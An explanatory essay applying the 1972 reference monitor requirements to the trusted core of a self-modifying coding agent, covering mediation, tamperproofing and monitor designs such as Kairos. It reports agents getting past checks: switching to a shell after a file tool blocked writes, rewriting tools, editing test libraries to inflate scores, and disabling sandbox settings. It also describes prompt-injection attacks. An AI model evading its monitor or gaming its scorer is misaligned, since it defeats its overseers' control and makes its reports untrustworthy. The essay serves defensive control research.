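# Reference monitor requirements for the trusted core of a self-modifying system

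## The 1972 reference monitor and the program that rewrites itself

A reference monitor is an abstract checker that stands between a computer's programs and its resources. When a program tries to read a file, write to memory or use a device, the monitor compares the attempt with a record of what that program may do, then allows or refuses it. A 1972 planning study for the US Air Force gave the idea its lasting form and set three requirements for any real mechanism that does the checking: it must check every access, no program may alter it, and it must be small enough for people to show that it is correct. Builders of secure operating systems have worked to those requirements ever since. The best-known result is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers have a machine-checked proof that its code is correct.

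Designers of AI agents now cite the same study for a different sort of program, one that rewrites its own code and tools as it works. Nobody can vouch for such a program by inspecting it once, because it may have changed by the next day. People might still be able to vouch for a small part that never changes and that checks everything the rest does. It is harder to say whether the 1972 requirements work for such a part, and the answer depends largely on what those requirements originally meant.

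### The Air Force's problem

Early military computers kept secrets separate by serving one user at a time, so operators could isolate each run and take the precautions its data required. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, describes how time-sharing ended that arrangement. A time-sharing system keeps several users' programs in main memory at once and relies on the operating system, itself a program, to keep them separate.

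The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and people with none, to share the same machines. Two of its commands estimated that less than one percent of the data in their planned systems was classified, but that small share determined how they would have to run the entire systems. At the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon, users also wrote and ran their own programs. To stay safe, the Air Force could clear everyone to the highest level, buy separate computers, or do classified work at night with the terminals disconnected. The first volume of *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) put the cost of these workarounds at about $100 million a year. The estimate came from the study's ten-member panel, chaired by Edward Glaser of Case Western Reserve University. James P. Anderson, whose company held the contract, wrote the report for the panel.

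The panel called the threat the malicious user. Computer security had mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine, and the panel thought those defences adequate. A malicious user, however, already has a legitimate account. If the system lets him write programs, then in Anderson's words he "has the use of the computer as a tool to help his penetration". He looks for a flaw in the operating system that will give him supervisory control, the privileged mode in which the operating system itself runs. He can then make its routines fetch files for him, replace parts of it with his own code, or try to obtain the list of users and their passwords. Taking away his programming languages limits the attack but doesn't prevent it, since he can still feed the system false parameters and nonsense commands, or trigger a trap door that an accomplice planted.

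In the first volume, Anderson estimates that a person who knew the system could find and exploit a flaw in virtually any machine on the market with a month's work and less than $3,000 in total. If the manufacturer first repaired every known flaw, the cost rose to about $8,000. By contrast, one round of repairs to a large system after a successful break-in had taken more than 250 changes and 10 to 15 person-years. These are rough figures from the panel's own experience of penetration exercises, but repair took so much more effort than attack that precision hardly matters. The panel also had little faith that hired attack teams could show a system was secure. Every team it knew of had got in, and if one ever failed, the owner still would not know whether the system was secure.

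So the panel gave up on patching and asked for a design that let a user run any program but access only what he had permission to access.

### Subjects, objects and the checker

In this design, a subject is the active party in an access, in practice a process (a running program) acting for some user. An object is what the subject accesses, such as memory, a file, a device or a communication channel. The policy specifies what each subject may do to each object. Anderson presents it as a matrix, a layout borrowed from Graham and Denning. Each row is a subject, each column is an object, and each cell lists the kinds of access allowed, such as reading, writing or executing.

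The reference monitor is the abstract idea of a checker that validates every access a program makes against that matrix. The reference validation mechanism is the hardware and software that implement the idea in a given machine. Later writers often lose this distinction, but all three requirements concern the mechanism, because an abstract idea can't have bugs or be tampered with.

Anderson placed the mechanism inside a security kernel, which also controls who may use the system and keeps the record of authorizations. The trusted computing base (TCB), a broader term from the following decade, is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a stated guarantee. What belongs to the TCB therefore depends on the guarantee. For example, a faulty clock might break a guarantee about when a task will finish without affecting a guarantee that programs cannot read each other's files.

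The matrix has to come from somewhere else. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk actions by AI systems, describes a reference monitor as parametrized by its policy, meaning that the concept fixes where enforcement happens but leaves open which actions should be approved. Anderson was also modest about the mechanism, calling it a device for containing programs rather than a model of secure computing. He relied on other defences for tasks such as identifying each user, protecting the building and telephone lines, and ensuring that the hardware worked.

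### The three requirements and their reasons

Section 3.4 of the second volume lists the requirements, one of which is that the mechanism "must be tamper proof". Anderson thought this self-evident. If anybody can alter the mechanism, through a program or by hand, its integrity is not guaranteed, and a certificate for the system would be meaningless. Here, tamperproofness means that the checked program cannot alter the checker or anything the checker relies on.

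The mechanism also "must always be invoked", a requirement called complete mediation. Anderson explains that the check must apply to all programs, including the operating system. Computers in 1972 had memory protection, hardware that kept a user's program inside its own area of memory, but most suspended it while the operating system ran. On those machines, a program that could not read a file directly could send the operating system a carefully crafted request, and the operating system would read the file without restriction. The first volume adds that if designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and open to full analysis.

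The remaining requirement is verifiability, which means that the mechanism "must be small enough to be subject to analysis and tests". The wording varies. In section 3.4, the tests are meant to assure that the mechanism is correct; in the first volume, their completeness must be assured; and a few pages further on in the second volume, they may have to be exhaustive. Section 3.4 is the most demanding because it equates the requirement with being "capable of being proved to be correct". This was ambitious for 1972, but the threat calls for it, because tests sample the cases that testers think of and a malicious user looks for one they missed.

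Redefining the mechanism to meet one requirement can make it fail the others, as Anderson shows with the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program with a bounds register, which holds the limits of the memory that the program may address. Most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Counting GCOS III as part of the mechanism would make the mechanism far too big to analyse, and penetration teams had already shown that GCOS III protected itself poorly.

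Later writers have restated these requirements many times. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave eight design principles for protection. One of them, complete mediation, says "Every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Their case for small mechanisms is, if anything, better than Anderson's. Users do not normally try forbidden routes, so an error that opens one will not show up in normal use, and someone has to find it by reading the code line by line. They also pointed out that protection mechanisms often have to protect themselves. In their example, the supervisor program keeps the table of each user's memory limits in its own memory, which those limits prevent users from reaching.

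The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for rating secure computers, repeated the three requirements and used the term TCB so that it could also rate systems too large or complicated to satisfy the third. Engineers of high-assurance systems use the acronym NEAT (non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamperproof), which splits complete mediation into two requirements. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) requires a mechanism that is non-bypassable, tamper resistant, and small or structured enough for evaluation. This version is weaker, since "tamper resistant" promises less than "tamperproof" and a well-structured checker can still be very large.

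### Programs that change themselves

A self-modifying program changes the code, prompts, tools or weights that determine its own later behaviour. Prompts are the written instructions that a language model works from, and weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. Everything the program may rewrite is its mutable part. The trusted core is the part that checks the system's accesses and that the system cannot change.

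Anderson's panel was planning for users who brought their own programs, so the mechanism had to hold against any program. That is why the 1972 design appeals to people who build agents. If a guarantee holds for every program a user could load, it also holds for whatever the agent turns itself into, so long as the agent cannot tamper with the mechanism. The obvious alternative is to inspect each new version, but a self-modifying agent may produce one every hour. The panel had already complained that so much of an ordinary operating system was privileged that the manufacturer's next update was likely to introduce a new security problem.

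Control engineers already use a similar division of labour, called runtime assurance. *From Intent to Execution Grant* describes an unverified advanced controller that runs the system while a trusted monitor checks whether its behaviour is still inside a safety envelope.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, apply the argument to agents that evolve while in use. An agent's memory, instructions, skills, tools, helper agents, the code that organizes its work, and the model itself can all change. In one of their examples, a user permits a coding agent to diagnose a failing test. The agent later replaces its local test routine with one that uses the network, but it still has the permission the user gave it before the change. Zhang and Zhang therefore treat the whole agent as a possible adversary and place the check in an external monitor that it cannot modify.

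Their central result is short. Let $S_t$ be the state of the agent and its surroundings at time $t$, and let $a$ be an action that the agent attempts. $\mathrm{Eff}(S_t,a)$ is the set of effects the action really has, $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ the set of effects that the monitor has verified as the request, $P_t$ the authority active at that moment, and $B$ a ceiling that the user fixed at the start. For every action the monitor admits,

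$$\mathrm{Eff}(S_t,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B.$$

The agent's effects stay under the ceiling whatever the agent has become. The proof takes one line because the result follows almost directly from the premises. Two of these are Anderson's requirements that every protected effect pass through the monitor and that the monitor be outside the agent's control. His verifiability requirement is not a premise. Zhang and Zhang put defects in the monitor's implementation out of scope, which amounts to assuming that somebody has already shown it to be correct. The left-hand inclusion needs the most care because it is the only place where the agent's state enters the proof. A rewritten tool can do more than its name suggests, so a monitor that approves tools by name does not limit what they do.

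The ceiling also limits how much authority an agent can gain through good performance. Passing tests may be a reason to switch on more of the authority inside $B$, but if the agent can produce that evidence itself, the security guarantee is no tighter than $B$. Zhang and Zhang conclude that authority may depend on performance only where there is also "a bound that no performance can move".

Citing the requirements is easier than meeting them. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that sits where data enters and leaves the host machine and runs on every event in both directions. Its designers build complete mediation but assume tamperproofness and small size. Many agents in daily use have much less. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audits coding agents against Anderson's criteria and finds that rules written into the prompt satisfy none of them.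 The model can disregard such a rule, other text in its input can override it, and nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network will obey it.

### A coding agent and five objects

Consider a coding agent that rewrites its own source and tools in order to get better at programming. A set of private tests determines its score, and it reaches the network through a gateway, a single relay that forwards some requests and drops others. Five objects matter. The workspace holds the agent's source, prompts and tools along with the code it is working on, so writing to the workspace is how it modifies itself. The other four are the private tests, the network gateway, a log of what the agent has done, and a compute budget that limits how much processing it may use. The policy, in Anderson's layout, is this:

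| Subject | Workspace | Private tests | Network gateway | Log | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write | no access | read, write (approved addresses only) | no access | read |
| Trusted core | read | read | read, write | read, append | read, write |
| Operator (a person) | read, write | read, write | read, write | read | read, write |

For the gateway, writing means sending a request and reading means receiving the reply. The agent's row covers every process it starts, since otherwise it could launch a helper with more rights than it has. The core has a row too, because Anderson's check applies to both the system's own code and its users. The core reads the workspace and the private tests to run the tests against the workspace, and gives the agent a score. If the agent could read the tests, it could write code that passes them and does nothing else. Write access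 would be worse, since the agent could then change what counts as passing.

The log and the budget are in the table because current agents tend to lack any equivalent. Li and colleagues looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating systems textbooks. They found 65 missing, including resource quotas and an audit record that the audited program cannot alter. An agent that keeps its own log can delete entries from it, and an agent that sets its own budget is not limited by it. The agent also gets no read access to the log, because Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege says a program should have only the rights it needs for its job. It may read the budget because it has to plan its work.

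The stored copy of the table also needs protection, so it belongs inside the core with the core's own code, the supervisor's list of memory limits, and the gateway's list of approved addresses. The operator can change any of these, but the agent cannot.

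## Complete mediation of every access

A policy table has no effect unless some mechanism checks each access against it. A coding agent makes millions of accesses a second, most of them ordinary reads and writes of memory, and checking each of those in software would make the machine extremely slow. Designers therefore have the processor's hardware check memory accesses, while the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, checks the less frequent requests to use files and devices or to send messages to other processes.

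### A memory write and a kernel call

Suppose the agent's process stores a number at some memory address. That address is virtual, so it has meaning only within that process. Before the store takes effect, a circuit called the memory management unit looks up the address in the process's page table. The kernel maintains this table, which has an entry for each small block of memory, typically 4 kilobytes. Each entry gives the block's physical location and a few permission bits, including one that allows writing and one that reserves the block for the kernel. If the bits allow the write, the hardware substitutes the physical location and completes the store. Otherwise the processor abandons the instruction and jumps to a fixed point in the kernel, which normally kills the process. The agent's page table has no usable entry for the trusted core's memory, so the agent can't reach that memory through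 any address available to it.

Anderson wanted hardware to check every access. He thought software checks might be fast enough for some applications, but not for a system whose users write their own programs. On the machines he favoured, every piece of code or data a program used had a descriptor, a protected value that leads to the object's physical address. A page table entry serves much the same purpose.

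Now suppose that the agent wants to send a request to the network gateway, which runs as a separate process. In a capability system such as seL4, it needs a capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and the rights to it. The kernel keeps these tokens in its own memory, and the agent's process knows only their slot numbers. The call then goes as follows:

1. The process puts a slot number and its message where the kernel will look for them, and executes a trap instruction. The processor switches to privileged mode and enters the kernel at an address that the process cannot choose.
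2. The kernel looks up the slot in the calling process's own table. If the slot is empty, the call fails.
3. The kernel compares the capability with the request. The capability must name an object that can receive messages, and its rights must include sending.
4. If both conditions hold, the kernel delivers the message. If either fails, it refuses the call.

The agent can reach an object only through this lookup. The agent's table has no slot for the private tests, so it cannot form a request for them. In Linux and other systems that find files by name, any process can ask for any name, and the kernel's programmers have to remember to put a check on every route from the name to the file.

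### Remembered answers and changing state

Real machines do not repeat the whole check on every access. Reading the page table requires extra memory accesses, so processors keep recently used entries in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer. If the kernel withdraws the agent's permission to write to a block, it must also clear the old entry from every processor that might hold a copy. Until it does, the agent can keep writing. Unix has a similar problem with files. The kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, then gives the process a handle for later reads and writes. Changing the file's permissions afterwards does not affect handles that processes already hold.

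Revocation means taking back access that a process already has, and each cached result of an access check makes it harder. Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to be sceptical of any proposal to cache check results for speed, and to update cached results whenever authority changes. seL4 records which capabilities derive from which others, so it can find and delete all copies of a capability that its owner wants to revoke.

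Agent software can also fail at revocation more crudely. When Li and colleagues used the stop command in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, the program reported success and removed the background task from its list, but the process kept running. An operator who trusted the list would have thought the agent had lost access it still had.

State can also change between a check and the access it was meant to cover. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating system security, gives the example of the Unix call that opens a file. The process supplies a name, and the kernel follows it through directories, and perhaps links, to the file. If a monitor approves the name at the start of the call, another process may then rename something along the way so that the name leads to a different file. Linux therefore puts its checks deeper in the kernel, where it checks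 each directory, link or file itself once the kernel has found it. seL4 finishes checking a request before it starts to carry it out, and on a single processor no other process runs in between.

The gap can be much longer when an agent manages servers. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that proposes to open a firewall port. A policy gate approves the proposal and signs a certificate, but before the agent uses it, someone decommissions that part of the network or the operators declare an emergency. The paper's broker therefore checks again when the agent tries to act. The request must match the approved operation, target and parameters, the certificate must be unused, and the live system must still resemble its state at approval.

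Operators can revoke all outstanding approvals at once by advancing a counter. Each certificate records the counter's value at the time of approval, and the broker refuses any certificate whose value is out of date. It also refuses if it cannot reach the service that keeps the counter. This narrows the gap but does not quite close it, because cloud platforms can be slow to report their own state, as He and Yu acknowledge. Their design also needs the platform to reject changes that do not come through the broker, and the agent to hold no credentials of its own, because one forgotten password would let it skip all of these checks.

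### Accesses that miss the check

Page tables restrict only the processor's access to memory. Disk controllers, network cards and graphics processors can read and write main memory through direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor's memory management unit. A driver, the program that operates a device, tells the device which addresses to use. If the agent controlled a driver, it could make the device overwrite the trusted core without changing any page table. In 1972, Anderson listed the input/output interface among the main points of attack.

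The usual remedy is an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which puts a second set of tables between the devices and memory. The kernel assigns certain blocks of memory to each device, and the hardware stops transfers to any others. This restores mediation only if the kernel switches the unit on before an untrusted driver can use a device, and only if the agent cannot edit the tables. Without an IOMMU, the trusted computing base has to include the driver of every device capable of DMA, such as a graphics processor on which the agent trains or runs models.

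Mediation also fails when privileged code acts on a program's behalf. Anderson wrote that one practical reason the operating systems of his time were so exposed was that a service routine usually could not identify the program that had called it, and therefore could not check whether that program was entitled to what it requested. He proposed running most of the operating system's services with the calling user's descriptors, so that a routine could access only what that user could.

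The coding agent's trusted core could easily make the same mistake. To score a new version of the agent, the core must run code from the workspace against the private tests. If it loads that code into its own process, the code runs with the core's permissions and can read the tests. The core should instead run the code in a separate process with the agent's permissions, pass it the test inputs and compare the outputs itself. Afterwards, the core should discard everything that process wrote, because it could include the test inputs.

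Linux relies on programmers to insert checks in the kernel source wherever they think one belongs, instead of adopting Anderson's remedy. Its kernel code can reach all of memory. Many of the checks use Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework of hooks through which the kernel calls the policy module the administrator has chosen. For example, when a process changes its position in an open file, the kernel finds the file, calls the hook and continues only if the hook returns no error.

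Developers placed the original hooks by hand. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) observed that checks inside the kernel are safer and faster than checks at its entrance, but that showing they cover everything is harder. Their tools examined a running kernel and found some misplaced hooks, but could check only the code that the test programs exercised.

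The same three researchers then tried static analysis, which examines source code without running it. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, identified twelve kinds of kernel data that need protection, such as files, sockets and shared memory. Their tool, CQUAL, attaches labels to the types of variables in a C program. Variables for protected objects began as "unchecked", functions that operated on those objects required "checked" ones, and only a hook could change the label. Any path that reached an operation without passing a hook produced a type error. The analysis found some potential vulnerabilities. The researchers showed that one was exploitable, and later kernels included the fix.

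That was a good result for simple tools, but a clean report from them would not have established complete mediation. The method skipped global variables, which accounted for less than 2 percent of the protected objects, and it assumed that the twelve types were the only way to reach the kernel's data. A "checked" label meant only that some hook had run, and it might have been the wrong one. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger inferred which hooks an operation needed from what they had observed in a running kernel. If the kernel always left out a check, they could wrongly conclude that the operation didn't need it.

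### Prompts, tool calls and the system boundary

An agent's developer must also choose where to put the check. For example, if only the prompt forbids the coding agent from reading the private tests, nothing checks its access to them.

The developer could put the rule in the harness, the program that surrounds the model and carries out its tool calls. When the model asks the file tool to read something, the harness compares the path with a list. This check runs outside the model, but most coding agents also have a shell tool, which runs any command line. The harness receives only the text of the command, which might run the project's build script, and the file accesses happen later, inside the programs that the command starts. Searching the text for forbidden paths does not help much, because a program can work out a path as it runs and the agent may have written the build script itself.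 To predict the accesses, the harness would need a general method for determining what an arbitrary program will do, and none exists. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an agent operating system, makes the same objection to tool hooks: they can inspect a tool's parameters, but a process that the tool starts can go beyond them.

Li and colleagues studied where existing products put their checks. They looked for 116 operating system mechanisms in agents and judged only 11 to work essentially as they do in an operating system. Another 26 were "degraded", meaning that the function exists but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids. Fourteen existed with a changed meaning, and the rest were missing. The researchers based 84 of these verdicts on analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 mechanisms in 13 experiments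 on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, with the same language model behind all three. In some runs a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, which showed what the harness would block whatever a model decided to do. The experiments confirmed 16 of the 25 verdicts, led to a more precise description for seven and changed two from missing to degraded.

Gemini CLI was the clearest case of incomplete mediation. Its file tool blocked writes outside the workspace even in "bypass", the most permissive of the three modes tested, but its shell tool had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the model used the shell to write a file outside the workspace, four times after the file tool had blocked it. A model doesn't have to be hostile to switch to a tool that works after another has failed. Network access had a similar gap. The web-fetching tools of Claude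 Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination, but a shell command reached an internal machine under all three products.

Some of these findings are less serious than they sound, because a user who chooses bypass mode has asked for fewer checks, and Codex CLI's other two modes use a sandbox that the operating system's kernel enforces, which is a much better place for the check. Five runs are also very few. But the Li team's summary seems generous in rating tool-call hooks as non-bypassable. The team adds that such a check is non-bypassable only for the path it covers, but complete mediation requires that there be no other path.

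A check at the operating system or at the edge of a virtual machine applies to the file access itself, however the agent produced it. But the monitor has less information about the purpose of the access. Zou and colleagues point out that a system-call monitor cannot distinguish an ordinary file write from one whose contents come from a poisoned note in the agent's memory.

### Holding effects before they leave

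*Kairos* puts the agent, along with its shell, tools and helper processes, inside a small virtual machine. The monitored channels out are a shared working directory, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives the task. A program on the host handles every operation on the shared directory, and a firewall sends all network traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. The monitor treats each crossing as an event

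$$e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v),$$

where $ch$ is the channel, $dir$ the direction, $op$ the operation, $obj$ the file or destination, and $v$ the content. A tool call and a script that the agent wrote a minute ago produce the same kind of event.

The monitor can release each effect, refuse it or defer the decision. The operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the parties that may receive it. If a rule forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it. The monitor releases the effect if the values that control it, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the recipient is cleared for the data. It defers all other decisions to what the designers call an oracle, which is either a language model or a person. The oracle cannot overturn a refusal.

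Deferral helps because a harmless action and the first step of an attack often look identical. In one example from the design, a guide from the internet leads an agent to install a script that will run whenever it commits code. The monitor holds the write, so the new file appears only in the agent's own copy of the directory, and the agent carries on. When the agent commits its work, the script tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks the transmission, and the oracle, which now has much better evidence, discards the script. The monitor can also hold a network request and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, the decision has to come first. Nothing can roll back the model's own context, so the monitor tells the agent which effects it refused.

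*Kairos* states three guarantees that hold even if the agent is entirely hostile: every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. It does not guarantee that the monitor will release the right effects, so the designers measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. *Kairos* cut successful attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. The agent completed 85.1 percent of ordinary tasks, about as many as without protection, but only 42.7 percent when the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred. Because the benchmark simulates its tools, the designers fed the calls to the monitor through an adapter. The scores are therefore evidence about the monitor's decisions, but not about whether the virtual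 machine has other exits.

### New code inside the boundary

The event $e$ does not identify the code that caused it, so the guarantees stay the same when the code changes. A self-modifying agent can therefore rewrite its planner, replace its test runner, or generate a tool and run it a second later, without anyone approving the new code first. The monitor checks whatever that code tries to do to the outside world. Anderson's panel reasoned the same way about users who brought their own programs, and seL4's proofs make the idea precise for arbitrary code.

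All of this depends on every exit being checked. *Kairos* deliberately leaves one exit unchecked. The proxy logs traffic to the company that supplies the language model but always releases it, because *Kairos* assumes the company is not working with the attacker. That may be reasonable for a commercial service, but an agent that can put any text in a request can still send the whole workspace to someone else's computers. *Kairos* notes that running the model inside the virtual machine would remove the problem.

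Other exits are easier to overlook. An agent may be able to look up internet names, fetch packages from a shared server, write to a cache that other machines read, or use a graphics processor with no IOMMU. It may also leak information through timing channels, which involve no authorized access. Someone should list the coding agent's exits from the configuration of the hardware and virtual machine rather than from the agent's list of tools. The agent can write new tools at any time, but all of them have to use the channels that the machine provides.

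The freedom to run new code also applies only inside the boundary. When the agent saves a tool in the workspace, the monitor approves only the file write. If the operator later copies that tool to an ordinary computer and runs it, the tool has the operator's permissions, which in this example include reading and changing the private tests. The operator needs to review the tool first or run it inside a separate boundary.

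## Tamperproofness of the core and of what it relies on

A check consists of instructions, the tables they consult and the settings that make the processor use those tables. A program that can change any of these can bypass the check. Hardware can protect the trusted core's code well, but finding everything else the core's decisions depend on is harder. Developers who miss an item may leave it where the agent can rewrite it.

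### Privilege levels, page tables and start-up

Processors run code at several privilege levels. On a typical server, applications run at the lowest level, the kernel runs at a higher one, and a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, may run at a higher one still. Some instructions work only at the higher levels, including those that choose the current page table and those that set the control registers, which switch protection features on and off. The agent's process cannot execute these instructions.

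Page tables are themselves stored in ordinary memory. If the agent could write to its own page table, it could add an entry for the core's memory, and the hardware would then allow the agent to access that memory. Anderson had this worry about the Burroughs 6700, a computer whose hardware used descriptors. User programs could reach some of the descriptors, so it was very difficult to be sure that nobody had altered them.

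Marking a block of memory read-only is not enough either. Slides from the Linux Foundation describe two ways around this: changing the permission, or mapping the same physical memory again at a writable address. The kernel therefore has to control every mapping of a protected block. A hypervisor can add another check because it keeps its own table, which translates what a virtual machine treats as physical addresses into real ones. If that table marks a block read-only, writes to it fail even if the kernel's table allows them. A proposal presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2023) would use a hypervisor to lock critical control registers and to keep Linux's keys, certificates and security configuration read-only.

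Memory that holds the core's code should be executable but not writable, and memory that holds its data should be writable but not executable. This rule, called W^X, blocks a common attack in which an intruder gets a program to store bytes as data and then run them. The core is exposed to this attack because it has to read whatever output a new version of the agent produces.

W^X does not protect scripts, because an interpreter reads them as data. If the core's scorer is a Python file, W^X protects the Python interpreter but not the scorer, so the core needs file permissions to protect the scorer. W^X also does not prevent the agent from modifying itself, since the agent can write a new program into the workspace and then start it.

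None of these protections exists until the kernel sets them up, so anyone who can change the kernel's file on disk, or the loader that reads it, can run their own code before then. Verified boot, which PC makers call secure boot, starts from a small program that nobody can rewrite. Beginning with that one, each program checks a digital signature on the next before running it, up to the core.

Measured boot keeps a record instead. Each program computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next one and sends it to a security chip before handing over control. The chip combines the fingerprint with the value already in one of its registers:

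$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{next program})),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice. An altered loader therefore cannot restore the value that the proper sequence would have produced. The chip signs the final value, and the operator compares it with the expected one. Verified boot refuses to run altered software, while measured boot runs it and lets the operator find out.

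Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, complained that system managers did not ask for proof that today's software was the same as yesterday's. He thought such proof should be a basic requirement, and suspected that they did not ask for it because vendors did not offer it.

Both methods check software as it loads, so they miss changes that an attacker makes in memory afterwards. Unless the machine records the lowest version it may run, verified boot will also accept an old version with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. For the coding agent, the boot checks should cover the core but not the workspace, where they would flag every legitimate rewrite as tampering.

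### Trusted and untrusted code at one privilege level

Privilege levels separate the core from other code only if that code does not run at the core's level. In a monolithic kernel such as Linux or FreeBSD, the drivers, file systems and memory manager all run at the same level and share one address space, so a flaw in any of them can give an attacker control of everything. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (2024), a survey, divides the remedies into designs that enforce isolation from a higher level, such as a hypervisor, and designs that enforce it from within the kernel's own level.

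In *Nested Kernel*, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2015) tried the harder option on FreeBSD. They put a small nested kernel inside the ordinary one and gave only the nested kernel control of the page tables. The rest of the kernel, which they called the outer kernel, still runs at the processor's highest privilege level, so the hardware would let it execute any instruction.

The design depends on a single bit in a control register of x86 processors. As Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *GENESIS*, explain, this write-protect bit determines whether the kernel itself has to respect read-only markings. When the bit is off, the kernel can write anywhere. The nested kernel marks all page tables read-only and keeps the bit on while the outer kernel runs. A change to a page table then goes as follows:

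1. The outer kernel calls an entry gate, a short fixed sequence of instructions that turns the bit off and starts the nested kernel.
2. The nested kernel examines the requested change. It refuses, for example, to make a page table writable or to map protected memory a second time.
3. If the change is acceptable, the nested kernel makes it.
4. An exit gate turns the bit back on and returns to the outer kernel.

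The nested kernel prevents the outer kernel from turning the bit off by making sure that the outer kernel's code contains no instruction that would do so. It scans new kernel code before letting the processor execute it, makes that code read-only, and makes all other memory non-executable to the kernel. The scan has to check for instructions starting at every byte, because x86 instructions vary in length and a jump into the middle of one may make the processor execute a different instruction. The gates also have to remain secure when entered partway through, since a hostile outer kernel can jump to any point inside them.

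The scan checks for a few forbidden instructions without analyzing what the code is for, so FreeBSD can still load new modules that the nested kernel's designers never saw. This is encouraging for self-modifying programs, because somebody can check a simple property of each new version without understanding the code. The overhead is also low. *Nested Kernel Operating System Architecture*, the project's own summary, reports average slowdowns of under 1 percent for the Apache web server, under 3.7 percent for a remote login server and 2.7 percent for compiling a kernel. Dautenhahn and colleagues also used the nested kernel to control and record writes to other sensitive data, which would suit a log that the rest of the system must not alter.

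Other processors lack this write-protect bit, so moving the design to them requires a workaround. Lee and colleagues use a feature that stops the kernel from touching applications' memory by accident. They give each page table a second, writable mapping, label that mapping as application memory, and lift the restriction only while the trusted part runs. Only the trusted part can then use the second mapping, which would usually be a way around protection. *Dorami* (2024) uses the hardware's rules for physical memory to do something similar in the firmware of RISC-V processors, where neither page tables nor a write-protect bit is available.

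These designs still depend on outside protections. Lee and colleagues assume that secure boot loads the system correctly and that the trusted part has no exploitable flaws. They exclude physical attacks, side channels such as timing, and devices that write directly to memory.

Many agent developers create the same problem by running the agent's tools and the code that checks them in one Python process. Python lets any module replace another module's functions while the program runs, and it has nothing like the write-protect bit. Putting the checker in a separate process or outside the agent's virtual machine is much easier than trying to build an equivalent.

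### The closure rule

Even once the core's code is safe, its decisions can still go wrong if the agent controls the information behind them. Whatever the core reads to make a decision therefore needs the same protection as the core. We call this the closure rule, because applying it means following dependencies until no new ones turn up.

Take the rule that the core keeps a new version of the coding agent only if it scores higher than the current one. For any item $x$, let $D(x)$ be everything $x$ reads to do its job, plus whatever produced $x$. Begin with the set $P_0$, which contains only the program that applies the rule, and repeat

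$$P_{n+1} = P_n \cup \bigcup_{x \in P_n} \bigl(D(x) \setminus E\bigr)$$

until the set stops growing. The set $E$ holds the exceptions. It has to include the new version itself, which the core reads but which the agent must be free to write. An input can go in $E$ only if the guarantee holds whatever the agent puts there. The new version qualifies if it runs in its own process without access to the tests, because bad answers will then simply earn it a low score.

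In the first round, the program needs the scorer to score each version. It also reads a policy file that sets how large an improvement must be and how much each test counts. In the second round, the scorer needs the private tests and a clock to enforce their time limits. Both programs also depend on the tools that build and run them, so the set includes the compiler, the interpreter and any libraries that the scorer loads.

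| Protected item | What the core uses it for | What the agent could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Runs the tests and adds up the results | Report any score |
| Private tests | Supply the inputs and correct answers | Make its existing answers correct |
| Clock | Enforces the time limits | Let slow versions pass |
| Policy file | Defines a sufficient improvement | Have worse versions accepted |
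| Build tools | Turn the core's source into running programs | Do any of these without touching that source |

The core also relies on the current version's earlier score, which it keeps in the log, where the agent cannot write. Everything in the table depends on the kernel, the page tables and the boot sequence.

If the scorer loads a testing library that the agent can edit, the agent can change the function that compares answers so that it accepts wrong ones. The scorer's source and the tests would be unchanged, so a boot check that covered only those would not detect the edit. A developer who divided the system by folder could easily allow this by putting the tests, scorer and policy file in the core and leaving the build tools in the workspace, because the agent needs a compiler and a testing library and is meant to improve its tools.

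The agent wouldn't need a hostile plan to do this. It might change the library for some ordinary reason, find that its score had gone up, and keep the change. *Self-Taught Optimizer* (Zelikman et al., 2023) found that under one percent of the self-improvement programs that language models wrote switched off a sandbox setting they could change. Even a rate that low matters when an optimizer tries thousands of versions, because one such version is enough.

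The remedy is to keep two copies of the tools. The agent can rewrite the copy in its workspace and use it to build new versions of itself. The core has its own read-only copy, which it uses for the scorer and never for anything the agent supplies. The second copy takes up some disk space, and the core does not get the agent's improvements to the tools.

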